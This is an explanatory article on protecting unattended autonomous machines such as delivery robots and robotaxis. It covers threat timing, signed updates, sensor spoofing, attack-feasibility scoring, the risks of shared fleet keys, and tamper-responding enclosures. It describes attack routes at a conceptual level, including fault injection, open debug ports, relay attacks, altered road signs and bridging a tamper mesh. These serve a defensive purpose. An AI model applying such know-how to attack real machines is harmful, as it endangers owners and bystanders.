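# Protecting Autonomous Machines That Run Unattended: Tamper Resistance, Sensor Guarding and Authenticated Updates

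## What an unattended machine is and what can be done to it

Protecting unattended machines is a branch of security engineering. It concerns autonomous systems that work within reach of strangers while their owners are away, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots, survey drones and remote sensing stations. The field combines computer security with the older craft of locks and alarms. It also draws on the physics of sensors, because a machine that steers by its measurements can go wrong when someone falsifies them.

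An unattended machine is an autonomous system that, for the period in question, has no person aboard, beside it or remotely connected who could intervene in time. Whether anyone could do so depends on the attack as well as on the staffing. Let *t*(notice) be the time until a person learns that something is wrong, *t*(act) the further time until that person's action takes effect, and *t*(harm) the time the attacker needs. The machine counts as attended against that attack only if

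*t*(notice) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm).

Suppose a remote operator needs 20 seconds to see an alert and open the video, and 5 more to send a command. That is fast enough to help a robot stuck at a kerb but too slow to stop someone from kicking it. If two people lift the robot into a van within a minute, stopping them would take a guard or the police, who arrive perhaps ten minutes later. The robot is therefore unattended as far as theft is concerned, even though it has a remote operator.

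### Remote staff, late help and no contact

Most commercial fleets have nobody aboard but do have remote staff. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that one operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three when the service began. Driverless taxis have fewer staff per vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. The agents answer requests from the driving software and do not watch the vehicles continuously.

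That arrangement suits traffic problems better than attacks, because a request goes out only when the software detects a problem. If an attack leaves the software's confidence high, *t*(notice) has no upper limit unless a passenger or passer-by happens to call.

In other situations, staff can come to the machine but take time to arrive. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if no remote specialist answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Motional said in a letter, which Markey's office published with Interiano's, that it may send field staff when remote advice does not solve a problem. Until they arrive, the vehicle remains in a safe stop, the lowest-risk state it can reach by itself.

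Signal delay is the smallest part of the wait for human help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at the shuttle operator May Mobility. A delivery robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour covers about 2 metres in 500 milliseconds. But the average time from request to advice is a matter of seconds, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The same robot covers 21 metres in five seconds, and field staff take far longer than that to respond.

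Some machines have no contact with an operator at all, such as a survey drone beyond radio range. European Union drone law uses the term "autonomous operation" only for this condition, which it defines as flight "without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (EUR-Lex, 2025). A machine can also lose contact in the middle of a working day, when it drives into an underground car park or someone jams its radio. Since an attacker may be able to choose when this happens, the machine's own defences have to work without the remote operator, even in a well-staffed fleet.

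### What the missing operator would have done

A person operating a machine does a good deal of security work without thinking of it that way. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, points out that an autonomous system has no human operator to compensate for a malfunction in real time, which makes its security particularly critical. A mechanism has to replace each of the operator's habits, and each mechanism has a weakness that the operator did not have.

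| What a person does | What has to replace it | Where the replacement is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a hand on the lid or a covered lens | Switches and motion sensors in the body; checks that each sensor still delivers plausible data | It registers only the signs its designers foresaw |
| Doubts a strange reading or message | Comparison between sensors; proof of who sent the message | Sensors that share a weakness can agree on a false value |
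| Calls for help | An automatic alarm, plus a regular "all well" message whose absence alerts the owner | Jamming stops the alarm, and a missing message may just mean poor reception |
| Refuses an odd order | Software rules that reject unauthorised or unsafe commands | The rules rely on the machine's own data |
| Presses stop | An automatic safe stop | A stationary machine may be exactly what a thief wants |

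The safeguard that companies advertise most is the machine's ability to refuse dangerous instructions. All seven firms that answered Senator Edward J. Markey said their driving software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office contrasted this with a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident does not establish a failure rate, but it does show that checking the sender is not enough, because this sender was a genuine employee.

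Companies also disagree about how much a remote person should be able to do. Aurora's trucks have no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, which Interiano presents as a security measure because an intruder cannot use a function that does not exist. Tesla allows its staff to drive a stranded vehicle remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Before taking over, staff must log in with a hardware token, and the vehicle must be stationary. This lets Tesla recover stranded vehicles sooner, but it also adds a channel that the company must defend.

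### A delivery robot's day

The delivery robots that Woowa Brothers runs in Seoul for its platform Baemin are an example of unattended machines. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) gives the newest model's weight as under 100 kilograms and its top speed as 15 kilometres per hour. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the fleet has more than 20 robots, works 14 hours a day within about 2.5 kilometres of one store, and covers more than 7,000 kilometres a month by itself. That is roughly 12 kilometres per robot per day. A human steps in for the remaining 0.8 percent of the distance, or about 90 metres per robot per day.

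Before the store opens, a typical robot of this kind stands on its charger and downloads new software through the update channel, which the maker uses to send changes to the fleet. An attacker could try to substitute a forged version or, in a rollback attack, a genuine older version with a known flaw.

When the power comes on, the robot's computer loads its programs from memory chips. Someone who has the robot on a workbench can open the lid, connect to the circuit board and try to copy the secret keys or replace the programs.

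The first order comes from the backend, the servers that the owner or maker uses to send a fleet commands, maps and updates and to receive its reports. Breaking into the backend is worse than breaking into any one robot because a single false command can reach the whole fleet. Fleets are now large enough for this to matter. Serve Robotics (2026) reported 2,000 deployed sidewalk robots in 20 US cities at the end of 2025.

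Orders and video travel over radio links, usually the mobile phone network, with Bluetooth or Wi-Fi at close range. A nearby attacker can jam these links. A stranger can also get into the machine through a badly protected link, as researchers showed with robots from the Chinese maker Unitree.

On the pavement, the robot depends on its sensors, typically including cameras, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A strong light can blind a camera, and a transmitter can imitate satellite signals. A thief could also approach through a gap in sensor coverage. In *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화* (전, 2026), a Korean-language interview, the head of Woowa Brothers' robotics laboratory said that earlier robots had a partial blind spot directly behind them, so the new model has a rear camera. The camera's stated purpose is to help the robot cope with unexpected situations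 in traffic.

An AI model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, turns the sensor data into movement. Serve Robotics has replaced hand-written navigation rules with a model that uses lidar and cameras, and Rojas reports a one-third drop in supervisor interventions. A model can misread a scene that the camera has recorded correctly. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 demonstration in which researchers slightly altered a speed limit sign and caused Tesla cars to speed up by 50 miles per hour.

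The body is the easiest part to attack, and currently the part that strangers attack most visibly. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd pounding a robot in Los Angeles, a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge and three men in Sacramento slamming one onto the pavement. One Los Angeles robot lay face down, unable to right itself, until a passer-by set it on its wheels. Three hours later the same man found it on another corner, where a pedestrian was kicking it. These attacks take no technical skill, but they can lead to a technical attack, since someone can carry home and open a robot that cannot get up.

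### Firmware, hashes, keys and signatures

To defend against several of these attacks, the robot has to establish where the data it receives came from, and cryptography provides the tools for this.

Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips that runs the hardware from the moment the power comes on. The robot's main computer, motor controllers and cameras all have firmware. Anyone who replaces a part's firmware controls that part, whatever the higher-level programs do.

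A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one letter alters about half of the hash's bits. An attacker who could only guess would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find another file that matches a given hash. A hash therefore reveals a damaged file but not fraud, because a person who swaps the file can also swap an attached hash.

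Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles the data. This is fast and suits stored video or maps, but both ends must hold the key. If 2,000 robots shared one key, a thief who extracted it from one robot could read the data of all of them.

Public-key cryptography avoids the shared secret by using two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Other people can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key will decrypt it. The pair also makes digital signatures possible. To sign an update, the maker computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. The robot then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file it received.

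We can show the arithmetic of RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the update's hash is 4.

- The maker computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
- The robot computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which equals the hash of the file, so the robot accepts the update.
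- If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still yields 4. The values differ and the robot rejects the update.

Anyone can work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, chosen so that finding the factors is impractical. Real signatures also apply further steps to the hash.

The robot needs only the public key to check updates, so a thief who takes it apart won't find a key that can sign new ones. However, the thief might replace the stored public key with another. The check therefore has to start from a root of trust, which is the hardware and first code that a device trusts without checking and uses to check everything else. Neupane and colleagues trace the 2015 remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee to missing code signing, which let the attackers reprogram a chip that could pass instructions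 to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A certificate is a short statement that a public key belongs to a named server or vehicle until a certain date, signed by an authority whose public key the robot already holds. May Mobility's letter, in the same collection as Interiano's, says that anything connecting to its vehicles must use mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures web pages, and "mutual" means that both ends present a certificate. The company's system also blocks expired commands. This is necessary because a signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is recent, so a recording of yesterday's "unlock" command still has a valid signature today.

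### Attacks on the machine and attacks on what it perceives

All of these tools protect against attacks on the machine itself, in which someone opens it, changes its software or gives it commands. An attack on perception changes the signals that reach the machine's sensors without altering the machine. A robot with genuine software and valid signatures can still drive into the road because its estimated position is wrong by ten metres.

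In an early study, *Computer Security For Mobile Robots*, Hogge (1987) tested robot platforms for weaknesses and described threats ranging from accidental interference by untrained staff to deliberate "spoofing" of sensors by enemies. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it registers as real.

Radionavlab, a navigation research group at the University of Texas, uses the term "field attacks" for attacks that act on the light, radio waves, sound or magnetism that a sensor measures. These attacks can work from a distance and are hard to detect. Because they succeed even where software, data and networks are secure, the group's *Secure Perception* rates them a more menacing long-term threat than ordinary cyberattacks. That ranking is a forecast, and recorded attacks on delivery robots so far involve kicking much more often than spoofing. The reasoning is still sound, because better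 cryptography will not make field attacks any harder.

Car thieves already use relay attacks to exploit the way many cars detect their key fobs. These cars are meant to unlock only when the fob is close by, but any answer from the fob to a radio message counts as proof that it is close. In a relay attack, two devices pass the messages between the car and a fob that is far away. Hamad and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers unlocked a car and drove it off while its key was several hundred metres away. The researchers did not break any encryption or need to understand the messages, because they relayed authentic messages that were wrongly taken to show that the key was near. Manufacturers and standards bodies have settled on measuring how long the signal takes to travel and checking the signal itself, because many sensor weaknesses cannot be fixed at the level of data.

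Neupane and colleagues divide attacks slightly differently, calling those on sensors "physical" and those on planning and control "digital". These terms are awkward for a machine on a public street, where an attacker can also physically reach the memory chips with a crowbar. It is more useful to ask whether perfect checking of every signature would stop the attack. It would stop a forged update, but not a doctored road sign, a false satellite signal or tape over a lens, even though the attacker has to touch the robot to apply the tape.

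The defender has one advantage in this second group. Radionavlab argues that the physics of a field attack creates basic difficulties for the attacker, much as a hard mathematical problem does in cryptography. For instance, a false satellite signal has to agree with the motion that the robot's wheels and accelerometers measure at the same moment.

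## Deciding what to protect and against whom

An owner cannot defend a delivery robot equally well against kicks, forged updates and examination by a foreign laboratory, because every defence adds cost, weight or delay. A threat analysis sets priorities. The analyst lists what there is to lose (the assets), who might attack the machine and how long each attacker could be alone with it, then rates how feasible each attack is and how much harm it would do.

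Carmakers decide what to protect and against whom under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, and regulators require a risk assessment before they approve a vehicle type. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines how the standard treats attackers with physical access to the hardware. Such access is normal for a machine left alone on a pavement, so the method carries over well to delivery robots.

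### What there is to lose

The robot and its cargo are the obvious assets to protect, but their loss is usually the least serious, since a theft takes only one robot and the meal it is carrying.

A key is only as valuable as what it gives access to, which may be one robot's stored video or the command channel of the whole fleet.

The AI model is expensive to train and easy to copy, and its owner may never learn that a copy exists. CIRCL's *CVE-2020-10273 (GCVE-0-2020-10273)*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes factory robots from the Danish maker MiR that did not encrypt any of the intellectual property stored on them. Anyone with access to the robot could retrieve it, and someone on its network could do the same by combining this flaw with others.

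Recordings mostly concern other people. A delivery robot films doorsteps and passers-by, who bear the harm if the video leaks.

Bystanders' safety also belongs on the list, even though it is not the owner's property. A 100-kilogram robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour has about 870 joules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had been dropped from nearly 90 centimetres.

Breier and Hou recommend writing each entry as a property that must hold, such as "only the maker can approve new firmware", without naming attack techniques, because techniques change every year while the loss stays the same. The analyst then grades the safety, financial, operational and privacy harm separately, from negligible to severe.

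A list of assets can miss a point of attack, so it is worth also checking the machine layer by layer. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) does this for self-driving cars, giving the points of attack, consequences and possible defences for each layer from the controls to the radio links. Its top layer is the driver's dashboard and override, which the remote operator's console replaces on an unattended machine.

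### Who might attack, and for how long

| Attacker | Time alone with the machine | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Seconds to minutes | Amusement, anger, a free meal |
| Thief | Minutes on the street, then no limit | Cargo, parts, resale |
| Workshop employee | Hours to days, with tools at hand | Money from one of the others |
| Skilled owner or leaseholder | No limit | Removing a speed limit or a paid lock |
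| Competitor's laboratory | No limit, on a unit it has acquired | The AI model and the design |
| State | No limit, on several units | Recordings, or control of the fleet |

Breier and Hou use a similar set of profiles and add a remote attacker, who needs only a network connection. They point out that analysts easily overlook the owner, since people rarely attack their own property. But an owner who disables a speed limiter endangers other people on the pavement.

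These classes overlap in practice. A laboratory can buy a robot from a thief, and a thief can use a technique that someone else developed, so even street thieves can carry out technical attacks. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Toyota RAV4 that was stolen in 2022 by using a JBL speaker to attack its internal data network.

### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

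Attack-potential scoring turns these judgements into a number. It comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Developers use the scale to state which attackers they assume, and evaluators check whether the product resists an attacker of that strength, as Ruiz Gualda explained in *The public domain* (2009). ISO/SAE 21434 adopts the scale as one of three example methods, with these values:

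| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

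The analyst adds the five values. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Common Criteria uses nearly the same bands but names them by the potential an attacker needs, which can be confusing. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) rates a total of 20 to 24 as "high" attack potential, which the car standard calls "low" feasibility. That paper also gives 10 points for attacks that take up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17, so it helps to check which version of the scale an analyst has used.

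Suppose an attacker uses a published fault-injection method to extract a key from the delivery robot. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example with a brief voltage drop, so that it skips or corrupts a security check. For such an attack on an unprotected chip, Breier and Hou give reference values of 1 for up to a week of work, 3 for a proficient attacker, 0 for public knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment, for a subtotal of 8.

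In a guarded depot, the attacker would have to remove the robot's computer and put it back without anyone noticing. That window of opportunity is rated difficult, which adds 10 points, and the total of 18 makes the attack's feasibility medium. If the robot is stolen and the same attacker has it in a garage, the window adds 0 points. The total falls to 8 and the feasibility rises to high, although neither the chip nor the attacker's skill has changed.

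| Way to the key | Subtotal without window | Guarded depot (+10) | After theft (+0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 3 | 13, high | 3, high |
| Fault injection, published method | 8 | 18, medium | 8, high |
| Fault injection, first to develop the method | 14 | 24, low | 14, medium |

A debug port is a connector that engineers use to read and control a chip during development. If the factory leaves it open, the attack stays highly feasible even inside the depot. An attacker who can use the port doesn't need fault injection, so money spent on a more resistant chip is wasted until the port is closed. Of the ten published attacks on car parts that Breier and Hou reviewed, seven went through a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. They chose the ten by hand, so this is not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

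The bottom two rows differ only in what the attacker can look up. The first team may need weeks to work out a method, but once they publish it, a follower needs only days. Since a robot may stay in service for years, Breier and Hou advise rating attacks by what a follower would need. They also assume a chip has no resistance until someone has produced evidence of it, because a low feasibility rating amounts to claiming that the chip is strong.

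Expertise scores also go out of date as attackers get better tools. IOActive (2026), a security-testing company, reports that AI tools now supply much of the specialist knowledge once needed to attack robots, so the need for it is no longer a barrier. If such a tool lets a proficient person do an expert's work, the score in the bottom row falls by 3 points and the rating after theft moves from medium to high.

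Adding the scores can hide the fact that an attack takes longer than the available window. A difficult window adds only 10 points, even if the attack takes a week and the window lasts ten minutes. The analyst should therefore also compare the two times directly, counting only the work that the attacker must do on the target itself, because the rest can be done beforehand on another robot of the same type.

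The standard's other two example methods are worse for unattended machines. One rates every attack that needs physical contact as very low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades software flaws from 0 to 10, and multiplies four weights:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

Here *V* stands for the route of attack, *C* for its complexity, *P* for the access rights needed and *U* for whether a user has to do something. For physical contact *V* is 0.20, and the highest values of *C*, *P* and *U* are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so the result can't exceed 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. By either method, an open debug port that gives access to a key for the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. That may be tolerable for a server in a locked room, but it is harder to accept for a delivery robot that strangers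 can pick up.

### One machine or the whole fleet

Scoring the risk to a single robot leaves out how far the damage could spread. If robots share a key, stealing it from one exposes them all, including those locked in the depot. Giving each robot its own key limits the exposure to the robot whose key was stolen.

One team in Breier and Hou's review needed about three days of work to copy the firmware of a car's instrument cluster. If extracting a key takes as long, exposing a fleet of 1,000 machines with separate keys would take 1,000 thefts and 3,000 days of work, or more than eight years, compared with one theft and three days if the machines share a key.

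The owner's risk changes just as sharply. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone steals it and extracts its key, independently of the others. With separate keys, the owner should expect to lose one key a year. With a shared key, the chance that at least one extraction succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

and a single success exposes all 1,000 robots, so the expected number exposed is 632. At 2,000 robots the chance is 86 percent. A shared secret thus gets weaker as the business grows, even if the streets become no more dangerous.

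A shared secret also undoes the benefit of the guarded depot, because an attacker can use any robot of the type. The window of opportunity for such a secret is therefore always unlimited, and the right-hand column of the scoring table applies from the day the first unit leaves the factory.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a robot. GCVE (2020), another flaw catalogue, records that MiR's factory robots came with a Wi-Fi access point whose default password was widely known and appeared in manuals the maker handed out.

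Giving each robot its own key protects the others only if the backend checks that the key belongs to the robot being commanded, as well as that it is genuine. Each Shark robot vacuum had a digital certificate for connecting to the maker's cloud service, but a researcher found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could command others in the same cloud region, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). On a second vacuum that the researcher had bought, this gave access to the stored home map and Wi-Fi password, and on suitable models to the live camera. About 674,000 machines in one region gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, so the flaw might have affected that many, though this does not show that any were hacked. The maker fixed the problem in its cloud in July 2026.

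Flaws in connected services can expose recordings on the same scale. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) describes a flaw that gave access to live camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from thousands of vacuums.

It is often best to replace a secret shared by every robot with something that doesn't need to be secret, like the public key each robot uses to check its updates. In Breier and Hou's worked example, the designers replace a diagnostic password common to all vehicles with certificates, so that each vehicle holds only a public key.

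This solution does not work for the AI model. Every robot needs a usable copy, and even if each copy is encrypted with a different key, decrypting one gives a thief the whole model. The model's owner should plan for the thief's score, not the depot's.

### What a count of known flaws can tell an owner

All of these scores depend on judgement, but there is some data on how robots can be attacked. The largest recent collection comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, which opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, with data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79 percent) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the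 hardware.

Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. An owner has to treat the other flaws as still open, although some may have been fixed without confirmation.

VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community vendor-neutral, but VicOne is a security vendor. The community's description on CTFtime, a calendar of hacking contests, lists researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of the community's hacking village. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but the people who compiled them work in the business of finding such flaws.

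The figures are a good reason to close remote ways in. They do not show that 79 percent of attacks on robots come over a network, or that physical attacks are rare, because they count flaws that researchers have found and published, and researchers can look for network flaws at a desk. The databases leave out incidents such as a man trying to throw a robot off a bridge. Most recorded attacks on delivery robots are physical ones like this, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern among published flaws.

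Counting records also gives a flaw that nobody has used the same weight as one used a thousand times. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* lists 34 published flaws in software from Open Robotics, whose tools many robot makers use. Public attack code exists for 22 of them, but none appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. The existence of attack code is a poor measure too. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, and that fake ones written by AI are now common for prominent flaws.

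The lack of known attacks is equally weak evidence. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) gives a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and lists it as not known to be exploited, but that status dates from 27 minutes after the entry appeared. Catalogues include only attacks that somebody noticed, and unattended machines detect attacks poorly.

An owner can estimate how often incidents occur by dividing their number by machine-years of operation, but a record with no incidents does not rule out a significant risk. If 1,000 robots work for a year without a key extraction, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3 percent per robot per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one extraction across the fleet in the following year would be 95 percent. A year without extractions therefore does not justify letting the fleet share a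 key.

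## Preventing theft, opening and reuse

Vandals attack driverless taxis as well as delivery robots. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to at least five Waymo taxis. The men who slammed a delivery robot onto the pavement in Sacramento posted the video with the caption "Protecting the world from AI" and drew nearly 2.5 million views, according to The Business Times. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes a milder case from Philadelphia, where a 78-year-old woman habitually stood in front of the robots. Reports like these cover single incidents, so they do not show how often such attacks happen.

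Unlike these people, states sometimes want to keep the machine. A Chinese navy ship took a US Navy underwater drone from the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In September 2022 an Iranian warship took two American surface drones from the Red Sea and held them overnight. Even if a machine is returned, its captors may have copied its memory or added a part.

### Making a machine harder to take and less useful to a thief

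Weight makes a machine harder to steal, but two people can still carry a delivery robot a short way, and one person can move it with a ramp and a trolley. Bolting a remote sensing station to rock or concrete forces a thief to bring tools and stay longer. An owner can anchor a delivery robot only while it is parked.

An alarm helps only if someone nearby hears it and is willing to respond. People who attack a robot to film it may welcome the noise. A silent message to the owner is more useful, especially if it includes the robot's position, but a jammer or a metal-lined van blocks both the message and the satellite signals used to find that position. If the robot reports its position once a minute and the van drives at 50 kilometres per hour, the last reported position may be up to 830 metres from where the van is when contact ends. Reporting every ten seconds cuts this to 140 metres. A second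 tracker with its own battery, hidden elsewhere in the body, still works if a thief removes the obvious one, and it can report again when the van doors open.

Cameras can help identify a thief afterwards, but only if the owner keeps the footage and it shows a face. In January 2026 a burglar rode a Waymo taxi to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole clothes and left in the same vehicle. The car had about 29 cameras, according to Popular Science's *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*. But Waymo had erased the interior footage by the time police filed a search warrant in April. Government Technology reports that police could not identify a suspect from the remaining exterior video, which was blurred to protect privacy. The customer account may not identify the passenger either, since it could have been opened with stolen details or a disposable phone, according to Fox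 News' *Thief uses Waymo as a getaway car*.

An alarm that marks footage for keeping would not have helped, because nothing happened to the taxi itself. Keeping all footage for longer would have helped, but it would also make a leak more harmful. A narrower remedy is a contact point where police can ask the owner, within days of an incident, to preserve a particular recording while they apply for a warrant. If the robot itself is stolen, its video is useful only if it was uploaded before the thief cut the radio link, and even then it will not show the face of a masked thief.

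Brakes that grip when the power is off immobilise the machine without any software. For a 100-kilogram robot with a rolling resistance of 2 percent of its weight and a friction coefficient of 0.7 when its tyres are locked, pushing takes about 20 newtons with the wheels free and 690 newtons with them locked. This stops someone from wheeling the robot away, but not from lifting it onto a trolley. It also leaves a heavy object on the pavement that the owner has to collect.

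The last measure is to make the stolen machine worthless. The owner's backend can refuse service to a robot that it lists as stolen, but the thief may want only the parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and stop working in an unfamiliar combination. The paper is about chips used to train AI, but the method also suits a robot's computer, cameras and motor controllers. A thief can copy identifiers that are plain numbers, so each part should instead prove that it holds a secret key.

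The same report describes signed licences that could limit use even without a connection. Each licence names one device and carries a number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. A delivery robot that returns to its depot every night could run on a two-day licence, so a stolen one would stop within two days. A sensing station that makes contact once a month needs a licence of more than a month, which gives a thief longer use. The chip also needs a clock or usage meter that the thief can't reset by switching off the power.

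Another way to bind a part is to encrypt something it cannot run without, such as its firmware or calibration values. This has the usual weakness of a shared secret. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak working firmware for every device of that type. Binding also does not protect wheels, frames and bare motors, which have no electronics to check. It deters only thieves who know about it, and it obstructs honest repairers unless the owner can release a part for reuse.

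### Seals, barriers and enclosures that react

Once a thief has the machine indoors, the remaining protection is the enclosure around its electronics. Engineers distinguish three kinds:

- A tamper-evident enclosure does not keep anyone out, but an inspector can see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it. Examples are numbered seals and coatings that change permanently when disturbed.
- A tamper-resistant enclosure raises the cost of getting in beyond the means of some attackers. A thick steel box does this, as does potting, which means filling the space around a circuit board with hard resin.
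- A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect an attempt to open it and trigger an action, usually the erasure of keys.

Tamper evidence depends on inspection. Staff can check the seals of a delivery robot every evening, so an intruder has less than a day before someone notices. If the owner visits a sensing station once a year, a broken seal may reveal a theft of keys eleven months after it happened. Seals are still worth having on machines that go missing and come back, such as the ocean drones. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler to build than ones that respond to tampering, since they probably need no battery. They also mention that attackers can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War.

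Tamper resistance slows a thief down, which by itself helps little if the thief has unlimited time. It is more useful if the machine also erases its keys when it detects an attack, because the barrier then has to hold only until the keys are gone. For example, if a drill advances 1 millimetre per second and the sensing layer lies 5 millimetres above the circuit board, the electronics have 5 seconds to detect the hole and erase the keys.

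### How a conductive mesh detects a hole

The simplest tamper sensor is a switch under the lid, but an attacker can avoid it by drilling through the side. A conductive mesh detects this by covering the whole inner surface with fine tracks. In a resistive mesh, one long conductor folds back and forth across the surface, and a circuit measures its resistance by passing a small current through it. Cutting the track stops the current. If an attacker first bridges part of the track with a wire to keep the current flowing, the shorter path lowers the resistance.

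The alarm limits determine how large a bridge can go undetected. Suppose the track has a resistance of 10,000 ohms and the alarm sounds at a change of 5 percent. A bridge across a tenth of the track leaves 9,000 ohms and triggers the alarm, but one across a hundredth leaves 9,900 and does not. Tighter limits would catch the smaller bridge, but they would also cause more false alarms, because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 percent per degree. Even with the 5 percent limit, warming the robot by 13 degrees sets off the alarm. Designers therefore compare two tracks that warm up together, which cancels most of the effect of heat.

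A capacitive mesh measures how strongly neighbouring conductors influence each other's electric charge. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a flexible envelope, 18.5 by 9 centimetres and about 0.3 millimetres thick, that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, with insulation between the layers and shielding outside. The electrodes are 0.1 millimetres wide and the same distance apart. A circuit measures a difference in capacitance for each of 8 pairs of transmitting electrodes at each of 16 receiving electrodes, 128 differences in all. Each measurement takes about 0.39 milliseconds, so the circuit can scan the whole enclosure 20 times a second. A hole 0.3 millimetres across destroys two electrodes.

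### Making the key from the enclosure

No two such envelopes are alike, because the thickness and spacing of their layers vary slightly in manufacture. The mesh can therefore serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose manufacturing irregularities yield a key that the device does not have to store. The process has five steps.

1. In the factory, the device measures the 128 differences and sorts each value into one of several intervals. The sequence of intervals is the secret.
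2. It stores correction values, or helper data, that will later move each measurement to the middle of its interval. An attacker may read these, so they should not reveal which interval it is.
3. It derives a key from the secret, uses it to encrypt all its other keys, and then forgets it.
4. At every start, it measures the mesh again, applies the helper data, corrects the remaining errors and obtains the same key.
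5. If someone has drilled through the mesh, too many values fall into the wrong intervals. The device derives a wrong key, and its data remain unreadable.

If the intervals are 20 femtofarads (fF) wide, a value of 27 fF lies in the one from 20 to 40. The helper value is then +3, which moves the value to the centre of the interval at 30. If noise later changes the measurement to 25, the corrected value is 28 and still falls in the right interval, but if damage changes it to 5, the corrected value is 8, which falls in the wrong interval.

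Heating a cover can change its readings in much the same way as damage. Garb and colleagues analysed 115 flat covers built on the same principle, whose capacitance values had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (fF) across measuring points. Measurement noise was only 1.7 fF, but heating from 20 to 60 degrees shifted most values by up to 9 fF and the worst by 20 fF, even after a correction for shifts common to a group of electrodes.

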